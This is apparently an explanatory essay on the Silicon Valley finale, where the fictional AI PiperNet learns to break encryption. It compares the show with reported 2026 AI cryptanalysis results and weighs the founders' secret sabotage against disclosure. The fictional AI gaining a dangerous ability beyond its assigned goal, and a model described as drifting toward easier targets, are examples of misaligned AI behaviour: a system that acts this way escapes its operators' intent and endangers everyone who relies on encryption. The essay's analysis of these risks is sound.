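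Computing power would not make up for this. Hundreds of millions of phones together might perform a few billion billion steps a second. Even with the best published method, they would need something like a billion years to find one discrete logarithm for a 2,048-bit prime.

In 2019 the cryptographer Aron Gohr ran the closest test until then of whether an ordinary neural network could learn to break encryption. He weakened Speck, a small cipher from the US National Security Agency, by cutting its 22 rounds of scrambling to between five and eight. He then trained networks on pairs of encrypted messages. In some pairs the original messages differed in one particular way, and in the others they were unrelated. The networks had to tell the two kinds apart, so guessing would be right half the time. They were right about 93 percent of the time after five rounds, 79 percent after six, 62 percent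 after seven and 51 percent after eight.

Gohr combined these networks with a key search and cut the work of attacking 11 rounds to about 2^38 steps, significantly fewer than earlier attacks needed. So gradient descent can learn something about a cipher that experts had missed. But Gohr trained his networks specifically to detect patterns in ciphertext, and even they could detect almost nothing by the eighth of the cipher's 22 rounds. A network rewarded only for saving bits would have had a much weaker signal to learn from.

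### Claude's attacks on HAWK and AES

The attacks that Anthropic published in July 2026 came from Mythos Preview, a very different kind of system from a network optimiser. It is a large language model that can read research papers, write mathematical arguments and run programs to check them.

Its more important result concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds and two years of expert review in a NIST contest for new signature schemes. Its public key is, roughly, a disguised description of a simple lattice, and an attacker who works out how the disguised version lines up with the plain one can forge signatures. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker. A symmetry is a movement that leaves the grid looking the same, as a quarter turn does for squared paper. But mathematicians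 had not established whether anyone could find a suitable symmetry in HAWK.

Several copies of Mythos Preview found the attack while working together in a sealed computing environment and exchanging messages. One copy rejected the key idea as unworkable, but another pursued it, and the two eventually agreed that it worked. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

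The expected work of attacking HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the attack recovered working signing keys from two challenge keys in a few hours on one server. It also reports that a separate team using GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, attacked the scheme by a different mathematical route.

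The full-sized versions remain unbroken. The attack still takes exponential time, so the work multiplies with each fixed increase in key length, and HAWK's designers could restore its strength by doubling the key size. But compact keys were HAWK's main attraction. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that HAWK now very likely won't become a standard. He is particularly worried that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and that the model only applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

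Green thinks much less of the second result, an attack on AES. The version with 128-bit keys has 10 rounds, and Mythos Preview attacked a weakened form with seven. Earlier attacks on the seven-round form build a huge table of intermediate results and, at one stage, try 256 possible values against that table. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker doesn't have to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but with some further shortcuts the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

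The attack is still far from practical. The attacker must first persuade somebody to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice under one secret key, which would take more than a million years on a machine that encrypted a billion billion messages a second. Green calls the attack a modest improvement on work from 2013 and doubts whether all of the improvement is real, since nobody can run the attack and time it.

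Anthropic also described early results on two other weakened ciphers:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Rounds in the full cipher | Earlier attack | Mythos Preview's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 | 10 | 2^105 chosen messages | As many messages, 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA | 13 | 24 | 2^98 message pairs and 2^86 steps | Under 2^30 messages, less than an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 | 32 | Over 2^70 message pairs and 2^90 decryptions | Practical, according to Anthropic |

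The LEA result is a larger advance than the AES result. It is also easier to trust, because anyone can choose a random key, run the attack and check whether it recovers the key. But the attack works only on a version of LEA with 11 fewer rounds than the real cipher.

Green's explanation for this pattern supports the episode's choice of the discrete logarithm, which is a more believable place than AES for an AI to make a catastrophic discovery. Designers of symmetric ciphers such as AES can keep adding messy operations until no structure is left for an attacker to use, and he doubts that extra intelligence alone will change that. Public-key encryption needs a tidy mathematical problem with a hidden way to reverse it, and people have found only a handful. Green counts the discrete logarithm on elliptic curves among them, and says that too few people have studied these problems to be certain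 that no better attacks exist.

### Factoring records and old RSA keys

AI has also helped researchers attack RSA, though so far by improving how they carry out known methods. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that a French and American team set a record that year by factoring an 829-bit number, using 2,700 years of processor time across tens of thousands of machines. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that he used the same algorithm, the number field sieve, and an improved version of the same free software. AI coding agents helped him move the work to graphics chips and tune it. The main computation took about two weeks and would have cost around $414,000.

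A later record was RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored it in September with help from Claude and up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026). He too used a known algorithm, and said that the work didn't affect RSA-2048. The usual estimate of the sieve's running time supports this, since it implies that a 2,048-bit number takes about 90 billion times as much work as RSA-260. At Lu's prices, that would cost more than 30 quadrillion dollars, hundreds of times the world's annual economic output.

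In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents found a new attack on signatures that use 1,024-bit RSA keys, which the industry has already retired. RSA software normally adds fixed padding to the data before signing it, to make forgery harder. The Russian article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that the padding gives no protection if an attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. In that case, the attack is 1,600 times faster than the best earlier one and needs less than a thousandth of the computing power that factoring the key would take. This is a real mathematical advance, but it forges signatures only under that condition and doesn't reveal the key.

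### The lattice papers of November 2026

Anthropic's next results were closer in ambition to PiperNet's. On 30 November 2026 it released four papers about lattices, with findings from an unreleased Claude model. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that the papers don't concern RSA, despite rumours that an AI company had broken it. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

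Both standards use structured lattices. To describe an ordinary lattice in several hundred dimensions, a public key must list a great many numbers. In a structured lattice, most of those numbers follow from a few others by a fixed rule, so the key can be much shorter. But an attacker can try to exploit that rule. The cryptographer Chris Peikert stressed that the result affects only lattices with this kind of structure (Pearl, 2026, *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*). The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in lattices without that structure, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

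The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps is a power of the problem's size n, as in polynomial time, but the power grows slowly with n, as in n^(log n). This is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time, so for large enough lattices the algorithm is faster than every earlier method.

The lattices in use are far too small for the new method to have an advantage. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of 21 cryptographers, found that 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards with the new method. At these sizes, it is much slower than older attacks, which nobody can carry out either. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* explains that the advantage appears only as the individual blocks of the lattice get bigger,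 but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep each block at size 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks.

The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but the improvements matter only if they can reduce the computation needed to break the real standards. Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. It found no new attack for ordinary computers. IT-Administrator mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices that do run on ordinary computers, in slightly less than exponential time. They build on an OpenAI result that disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain problems always take exponential time.

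The quantum algorithm is hard to check because nobody has a machine that can run it, according to remarks by Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits reported in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic therefore also published its main claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. This helps, but Green warned in July that such a proof is only as good as the statement it proves, which an expert still has to read.

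To do what the episode shows, PiperNet's method would have to run in polynomial time on ordinary phones, at full key length, against a problem that people have studied since the 1970s. None of the published attacks does all of this. The one on HAWK works in practice only against a small challenge version, and the lattice algorithm is remarkably fast in theory but useless at real sizes.

### Research on request and discovery by accident

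Even a capable model like Claude needed a researcher's direction to find the AES attack. Claude ended its first runs by saying there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a good amount of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three substantive messages, two to tell Claude to stop looking for easy attacks and one to stop it from switching to another cipher. Claude produced about a billion tokens, or fragments of text, before the attack reached its final form.

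When the model could choose its targets, it drifted towards easier ones. An optimiser whose only goal was to save bits would have even more incentive to do this, since PiperNet could repack attachments, remove duplicate files and find better routes long before it made any progress on the discrete logarithm. For the story to work, Son of Anton must be able to do original mathematics and keep working on a problem that offers no reward until it is solved.

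The episode is more convincing about where the ability comes from. Anthropic says Claude's codebreaking draws on the same capabilities that let its models solve open problems in mathematics, and that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. A company that improves a model's mathematical ability may therefore improve its codebreaking without intending to. PiperNet's engineers are in that position, but none of them thinks to check whether their system can break encryption.

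Researchers now routinely test whether AI models can break encryption. In July 2026, researchers from Anthropic and four universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), five models broke between 65 and 86 percent of the schemes in the easier tier, and between six and 12 full-strength schemes in the next tier. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes the benchmark's creators as saying that AI attacks may soon match and in places exceed the published state of the art.

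The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. PiperNet's makers don't have that problem, because they can confirm a break by seeing it work. Green makes the same point about attacks like the one on HAWK, where anybody can run the code and see whether it recovers the key.

The Pied Piper engineers could have run a much simpler test than CryptanalysisBench by encrypting a thousand ordinary files with fresh keys and sending them through PiperNet. If the encryption was sound, a lossless compressor should have shortened no more than about two of them by 10 bits or more. The engineers could also have compared a fingerprint of each file before and after transmission, which would have caught a missing full stop. They would have had to repeat both checks for as long as the network kept improving itself, because a clean result would not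 rule out a problem with what it learned later.

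## Why the founders refuse to cancel, and whether their argument holds

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a product before launch would normally cancel it. Pied Piper's founders could do that, and PiperNet would never reach a customer's phone. They choose to humiliate themselves in public because they fear what other companies would do after a cancellation. Their argument, put together from dialogue in Computational Complexity and The Federalist's *In ‘Silicon Valley’ Finale Season, Pied Piper Succeeds All Too Well*, has four premises:

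1. PiperNet's ability to break encryption would be catastrophic.
2. Nobody can remove this ability and keep the network, because the network's success depends on it.
3. If Pied Piper cancels the launch without explanation, competitors will conclude that it built something worth copying.
4. If the launch fails in a ridiculous way, competitors will conclude that there is nothing to copy.

It follows that the launch has to fail, provided that cancelling, launching and failing are the only choices.

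The ability would be catastrophic, because it would break most public-key encryption. The claim that nobody can remove it rests on Gilfoyle's word. He says the network is doing what the engineers told it to do, and "everything that makes it successful is exactly what makes it dangerous". Richard protests that they "just need to fix it", but he doesn't say how.

### What competitors could learn from a cancellation

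Philosophers would call the founders' worry about competitors an information hazard. Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. He distinguishes several ways in which it can happen:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. PiperNet's code is an example.
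- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. In PiperNet's case, the idea is to let an AI and a compression algorithm improve each other.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out an idea that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary saves a lot of searching by learning which ones are promising.

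Cancelling the launch would release no code, but competitors would wonder why the company had abandoned a contract that was about to make its founders rich. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to hide an idea often backfire, because anyone who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

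Bostrom claims that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make somebody else more likely to achieve it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a fast way to solve discrete logarithms exists, and that its researchers would have a 30 percent chance of finding it if it does. The project would have a 0.3 percent chance of success, so few managers would pay for it. If the company learns that a method exists, the chance rises to 30 percent, a hundred times as high, even though the company still knows nothing about how the method works.

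Competitors would learn from a cancellation only that PiperNet had probably worked, since nothing about it would point to encryption. But Pied Piper wasn't looking for a way to break encryption. A company that copied its combination of compression and self-improving AI might get the same ability by accident, and might not notice a clue as small as a missing full stop. Keeping quiet about the codebreaking would therefore not be enough, and the founders have to discredit the whole network.

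A farce could do this through what Bostrom calls a signalling hazard, a risk that comes from what people's actions suggest about them. For example, serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks for fear of looking like cranks themselves. Bostrom counts this as a harm to society, since important research may go undone. The founders are trying to cause this harm. After the rats, an engineer who wanted to build a compressed network on people's phones would have trouble finding investors.

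A serious competitor probably would not give up so easily. PiperNet had already run at Hanneman's festival in front of a large crowd, and AT&T was impressed enough to come back. Laurie Bream knew that her own network had the same scaling defect, so she had good reason to wonder how Richard had fixed his. The rats came from an attempt to jam signals, which has nothing to do with whether the compression works, so she could reasonably conclude that Pied Piper's idea was good but its engineers were incompetent.

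Bostrom's categories explain why the founders are afraid to cancel, but they can't show that secrecy is the right response. He only catalogues the harms that information can do, and says he is not weighing them against its benefits.

### Ten rival teams

An invented example shows roughly how much the founders could gain from a farce. Suppose ten teams could rebuild PiperNet, and each team that tries has a 0.3 chance of succeeding within five years. Each team has a 0.5 chance of trying after an unexplained cancellation, but only a 0.1 chance after a farce. The teams decide and work independently.

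After a cancellation, each of the ten teams has a 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 chance of trying to produce the network and succeeding, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 percent. After a farce, each team's chance is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 percent.

This is a large reduction, but it doesn't last. Over five such periods, the chance that somebody succeeds after a farce is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78 percent. At these rates, the chance that somebody rebuilds PiperNet reaches 50 percent within about two years of a cancellation or about 11 years of a farce, a delay of roughly nine years.

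The result depends heavily on how well the farce works. If competitors remember the festival and each has a 0.3 chance of trying, the five-year figure rises from 26 to 61 percent. Even if the farce worked as well as the founders hoped, the figure would be 46 percent if progress in AI doubled a team's chance of success to 0.6. The Federalist calls the founders' solution unrealistic for a similar reason, arguing that innovation will not stop simply because it risks destroying us.

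Nine years would be extremely valuable if people used them to replace their encryption. But the founders can't tell anybody to hurry without revealing that they have something to hide. Cryptographers were already preparing for quantum computers in 2019, so some of the work would go ahead anyway. But they would work as if the threat were still waiting on quantum computers that nobody has built yet, unaware that ordinary phones could already do the same damage.

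### The options the characters skip

The A.V. Club describes the founders' dilemma as choosing the lesser of two evils. Gallaga complains that it is a "too-easy binary decision" that lets Richard avoid the hard work of fixing a dangerous product. The founders could in fact try several other things.

The founders could launch PiperNet without the AI. It would almost certainly fail, because the previous episode established, as The A.V. Club put it in its review, that Richard's algorithm can't deliver what it promises. The founders want a failure, and engineers who investigated this one would find a real scaling defect and no sabotage. But competitors might see the defect as a problem to solve, and some would probably try to solve it with AI.

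The founders could also test Gilfoyle's claim that nobody can separate the network from the codebreaking. They could start again from a version of the AI that had not yet learned to break encryption, require it to deliver every encrypted message unchanged, and measure how well the network runs. If the network could still handle a festival crowd, they would have a product worth saving. However, the AI might still find a way around the rule, and the test would take longer than the few days they have.

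A delay would give them time. The founders worry about an unexplained cancellation, but technology companies often postpone launches, and a dull excuse about billing software would arouse little curiosity. After several postponements, Pied Piper could run out of money and close like any other failed start-up. But AT&T might demand details, and more employees might have time to examine the code. The founders would also have to keep resisting the money.

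The founders could warn a few cryptographers or a government. Security researchers use the term coordinated disclosure for telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public. People who found real ways to break codes have faced the same choice. The founders could even prove their claim without revealing their method. A cryptographer would send them a discrete logarithm problem with a 2,048-bit prime and keep the answer secret. If they replied with the right exponent, the cryptographer would know that they could solve such problems.

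Such a proof would itself be an idea hazard, because the cryptographer would now know that a fast method exists. A government might also keep the method for spying. The founders would face what Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard, in which people become targets because of what they know. Intelligence agencies would be interested in five people who could read their rivals' messages.

We can use the ten-team example to compare a warning with the farce. Suppose fear of quantum computers would lead the world to replace its encryption within 15 years even without a warning, and a credible warning would shorten this to five. The danger is that a team rebuilds PiperNet before the replacement is complete.

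| Founders' choice | Chance that each team tries, per five years | Years until encryption is replaced | Chance that somebody succeeds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained cancellation | 0.5 | 15 | 99% |
| Public warning | 0.5 | 5 | 80% |
| Farce | 0.1 | 15 | 60% |
| Private warning, with no leak | 0.1 | 5 | 26% |

On these numbers, the founders are right to prefer a farce to a cancellation or a public warning. But a private warning is much better than all three. Even if rumours spread, it beats the farce as long as each team's chance of trying stays below about 0.29. Five years is an optimistic estimate for replacing the world's encryption, since nobody had finished a standard for the new methods in 2019. If it took ten years, the chance of disaster after a private warning that didn't leak would still be only 46 percent.

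If the founders warned people privately, they would also need an excuse for not launching. They could combine the warning with a delay, or even with the staged failure. Their argument doesn't rule out failing in public to discourage competitors while secretly telling a few cryptographers why the new standards were urgent.

### Broken encryption or cancer

Fortnow, in Computational Complexity, doubts that the founders should hide the discovery, because PiperNet might help scientists cure cancer. He writes, "I'd take broken encryption over cancer any day," and argues that people could still protect their messages with one-time pads or quantum methods.

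(The bitcoin advice suits P = NP better than it suits the founders. Mining relies on the hash function SHA-256, so a solution to the discrete logarithm wouldn't help with it. It would let them forge signatures and spend other people's bitcoins, which is theft.)

A reader of the blog agreed that the benefits of P = NP would outweigh the loss of encryption in the long term, but warned that economic and other chaos in the short term meant "we might not get to the long term". The reader recommended Matt Ginsberg's novel *Factor Man* for one approach to the problem. Another reader wished the characters had done something interesting with the AI instead of destroying it.

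Fortnow's choice is easier if the technology cures cancer. A practical algorithm for every problem in NP might help with an enormous range of scientific problems, but a solution to the discrete logarithm problem wouldn't. PiperNet's benefit is more modest, since it is a fast network that would help with genomic research. Even a small contribution could save many lives, because cancer kills around ten million people a year. If PiperNet added just one percentage point to the chance of finding a cure a year earlier, it would save 100,000 lives on average. We would have to weigh those lives against the people who might die if attackers tampered with cars or the power supply.

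Fortnow and his reader mainly disagree about the transition. Fortnow compares today's world with one that has a cure for cancer and less convenient encryption. The reader asks what would happen in between, before banks and power companies had replacements for their old systems. The founders could avoid much of this chaos by waiting to launch until the replacements were ready. So Fortnow's objection is a weak argument for launching PiperNet within days, but a strong one against destroying it for good. The founders could also keep the AI on machines with no outside connection and use it for medical research, which wouldn't require any customers.

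### Five people deciding for everybody

Fortnow knows far more than the founders about the mathematics involved and would have decided differently, but they never consult anyone like him. Five people decide for everyone who might have used PiperNet or been harmed by it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) examine a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose 20 countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them and is especially likely to have overestimated the benefits. This unilateralist's curse can arise even if everyone wants only the common good.

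In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N people estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(z) is the probability that an error is no larger than z, one person wrongly acts with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of the N does so with probability

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. One person alone would wrongly act about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 percent with four people and 58 percent with five.

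The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. Suppose launching PiperNet would be good, with a value of +1, and each of the five founders could ruin the launch. If they decided separately, there would be a 58 percent chance that at least one of them would wrongly ruin it. The most pessimistic founder would decide for everyone, and in the episode Gilfoyle is both the most pessimistic and the one who installs the faulty code.

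One remedy is for each person to assume that everybody else disagrees, and to ask whether acting would still make sense. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, two people should each act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. If four people can each block a launch, each should do so only if their estimate of the launch's value is below −1. Without giving numbers, Armstrong (2016) likewise advises in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that people who could each block a project should raise their estimate of its benefits.

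The founders, however, discuss the matter and decide together, and their agreement includes Richard, who resisted, and Dinesh, who wants the money. This removes most of the curse within the group. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five rely on the same explanation of what PiperNet will do and would all be wrong if it were wrong.

But once other companies can build the same thing, the secret lasts only as long as every company keeps it, so the company most optimistic about releasing it decides whether it gets out. Bostrom and colleagues describe how this happened with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

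Another of their cases is even closer to Pied Piper's. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell nobody, though he correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. The founders could face the same temptation if they heard that a competitor was close to rebuilding PiperNet.

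Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act or block something alone should do so less often, to cancel out the bias. The obvious first step is to share information, but they recognise that this may be impossible when the information is itself the danger. In that case, people can imagine a majority vote and follow the likely result. It is hard to decide whether the voters should be everyone able to act, everyone competent to judge or everyone affected. The five founders vote to destroy PiperNet, but most computer scientists might side with Fortnow.

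Scientists have also found ways to involve more people without telling everyone. After two studies that some people thought could help develop biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February. The founders could similarly have postponed the launch and consulted two or three cryptographers in confidence.

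One objection to the principle is historical. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what we now regard as progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may simply remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection doesn't help the founders much in any case, because they are acting alone to keep a secret rather than to reveal one, as Ellsberg did.

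Armstrong thinks the curse does little harm where society has other ways to catch mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite possible side effects, because later tests are designed to detect them. He worries more about new or poorly regulated technologies and about small risks of extreme harm, and he mentions large technology companies that can release a product to many people at once. Launching PiperNet to AT&T's customers would be such a release, with no later test to catch a mistake. This is a good reason for the founders not to launch on their own judgement, but a much weaker reason to wreck the company, since a postponement would also keep PiperNet off people's phones and leave a better-informed group free to launch it later.

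## How the sabotage is carried out, and what it leaves behind

The founders have only a few days to arrange their failure, and they tell nobody outside their group of five. Before the launch, Gilfoyle replaces PiperNet's working code with a worse version. The synopsis on HBO's *Exit Event* page calls the result the "biggest bait-and-switch that Silicon Valley has ever seen". The plan nearly collapses because two employees who know nothing about it do their jobs well.

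### A failure nobody could rehearse

According to MEAWW's *'Silicon Valley' Season 6 finale sees folkloric ending as PiedPiper literally lures*, Gilfoyle meant to disrupt every nearby network the moment PiperNet launched, with noise that would interfere with internet and GPS signals. This is cleverer than making PiperNet slow, because engineers would try to repair a slow network, but AT&T could hardly keep a partner whose product knocked out AT&T's own service.

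The sabotage is also reckless, because ambulance crews and pilots navigate by GPS, and people on a jammed phone network can't call for help. US law forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio signals. The founders want to protect the public from PiperNet, but their method could kill some of those people. Postponing the launch would not have created that risk.

They also can't fully test the code before the launch, because a jammer that worked in rehearsal would attract attention.

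### Gabe and John restore the working code

MEAWW credits Gabe alone with finding the fault, while The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley goes big and goes home in a dark, funny, wistful* (2019) names both John and Gabe.

In an ordinary company, restoring the original code would be excellent work. Release checks compare the installed software with an approved version and treat any difference as a fault. They don't test whether the approved version is a danger to the world, so they protect a dangerous product as effectively as a safe one. Many companies also use a program that monitors each new release and automatically restores the previous version if errors increase. Such a program could have undone Gilfoyle's change even if Gabe and John had gone home.

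Gilfoyle could have replaced the approved copy as well, so that the check found no difference. He could also have sent a short message saying he had made a late change and nobody should touch the code before the launch. This message would have been true, and it would probably have stopped Gabe without telling him why.

Telling Gabe and John the secret would have made a leak more likely. If each person who knew had a 1 percent chance of letting it slip in any given year, the chance of a leak within ten years would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent, with five people, and 1 − 0.99^70, or about 51 percent, with seven. The founders had a good reason to keep the group small, but they should still have given instructions to everyone who had access to the code.

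### Why the others doubt Dinesh

When Dinesh asked to be shut out, he warned the others that he would lie and beg. He was copying Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. The crew lost nothing by ignoring Odysseus, who had nothing useful to tell them, but Dinesh learns from Gabe that the working code is back, which the others need to know.

Unfortunately, an honest Dinesh and a greedy one would say the same thing. Both would claim that somebody had restored the working code, and both would ask for access to the system. Imagine that the others see a 5 percent chance that this has really happened. They expect Dinesh to report it if it has, and to invent it half the time if it hasn't. The chance that he is telling the truth is then

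0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.095

The others are right to doubt Dinesh, but a chance of nearly one in ten that PiperNet is about to go live is far too high to ignore. Gilfoyle could check Dinesh's claim by comparing a fingerprint of the installed code with one of the faulty version. A better rule would have kept Dinesh away from the controls but required someone else to check whatever he reported.

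Eggplante, a review site, points out that the precautions Dinesh took against himself lock him out when he needs to act. He still climbs the tower, although he could have become rich by staying at the bottom. The founders built their plan around keeping Dinesh out, and it succeeds only because he behaves well in the last few minutes.

### Rats instead of jamming

The code that Dinesh uploads produces a high-pitched tone rather than jamming anything. Eggplante describes rats pouring out wherever people are using the app, and MEAWW describes thousands of them swarming into the event hall. In the pest repellent anecdote that inspired the scene, the rats ran away from the sound, but in the legend of Hamelin they follow it. Rats in the streets could be fleeing the sound or following it, but rats that enter a hall full of phones are clearly moving toward it, as in the legend.

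It is doubtful that the phones could produce this tone. People hear sounds up to about 20 kilohertz, or 20,000 vibrations a second. Dogs hear up to about 45 kilohertz and rats up to about 80, so a tone that rats can hear and dogs can't must be above 45. Phones typically build sound from 48,000 samples a second, and each vibration needs at least two samples, which limits them to 24 kilohertz. Any dog near the launch would have heard a tone at that frequency. Jamming also uses radio waves, so to make a sound the code would have to drive the phones' loudspeakers as well as their transmitters.

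The launch therefore fails by luck. If the faulty version still contained the AI, a jammer that did nothing would have given AT&T's customers a working PiperNet, including its ability to break codes. Gilfoyle could have prevented this by removing the AI from the faulty version, so that no mistake in the rest of the code could release it.

### Who is deceived, and what it costs them

Everyone outside the group of five gets a false account of the launch, of the failure or of both.

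| Who | What they believe | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Its partner is trying to make the launch succeed | Its new network, and some of its customers' trust |
| Investors | The company has a product to sell, and later that its engineers were incompetent | Their money, and any say in what to do |
| Staff | They are launching what they built | Their jobs, their shares and their professional reputations |
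| Users | They are joining a new, private internet | The network, and a warning that their encryption could fail |
| The documentary maker | The failure was genuine | The true story |

Rowles puts the company's value before the launch at $8 billion. Paste reports that Russ Hanneman, the billionaire behind the desert festival, lost most of his money in the failure but later made it back in hair replacement. Paste also notes that AT&T owned HBO at the time, so the network's parent company is one of the main victims in the story.

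The deception caused only some of these losses. Investors valued the company at $8 billion because they didn't know what its product could do, and much of that value would have disappeared if the founders had told the truth. But the investors would still have had a company to sell or repair, and the staff would have kept their reputations. Anyone who bought shares between Richard's discovery and the launch has the strongest complaint, because the founders knew the price was about to collapse.

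Real officers who did this could expect lawsuits and possibly prosecution. The company's shares evidently trade publicly, since the television host Jim Cramer urges his viewers to sell them. Rule 10b-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission forbids fraud in connection with buying or selling shares, including false statements about material facts and statements that mislead by omitting them. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied holding merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A secret plan to wreck the company's main product would clearly meet that test.

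The Court also said that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak, so the founders might lawfully have said nothing for a few days. It is much harder to defend Richard going on stage to present PiperNet when he knows that Gilfoyle has sabotaged it.

The founders would also have duties to the company. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where officers must act loyally and in good faith. In a 2006 case about Disney, the state's supreme court counted deliberately acting for a purpose other than the company's best interests as bad faith. Wrecking a company to protect the public fits that description, however noble the purpose. But officers also may not knowingly break the law for profit, and a network that decrypts strangers' messages would probably violate US wiretapping law. The founders would have had strong legal grounds for stopping the launch,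 but they should have raised them confidentially with the board.

This is a real conflict, because a director who wanted the money could have leaked the secret or insisted on launching. The founders might reasonably conclude that the danger justified breaking their duties to the company. That would excuse them from telling the board, but it wouldn't excuse letting people keep buying the shares.

The show's makers found the secrecy satisfying. Hunt quotes Berg describing the founders' position as "acting like you're a pariah while secretly knowing the truth". Gabe and John don't have that consolation, because they don't know the truth. They share a disgrace they didn't choose, and they may even blame themselves for it.

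They also know enough to expose the deception. Gabe knows that somebody changed the code, that he changed it back, and that he gave Dinesh the drive with the faulty version just before it ran. The company's records would presumably show that Gilfoyle restored Dinesh's access minutes before the upload. Bill Gates has none of this evidence, but according to The Federalist he still says in the documentary that "something doesn't add up", because Pied Piper had seemed likely to succeed. An interviewer who took him seriously could have started with Gabe. John would also be easy to find, since he now works at Gilfoyle's security firm, according to The A.V. Club.

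### Two thumb drives

The episode has two important thumb drives, which are easy to confuse in summaries. Gabe gives Dinesh the one that holds the faulty code. Viewers last see an orange drive, presumably the same one, plugged into equipment at the top of Salesforce Tower, where Dinesh made the upload. It could be used to show that the fault was deliberate, which would destroy the cover story. Someone could use Richard's drive, which is missing from his desk ten years later, to bring back the technology.

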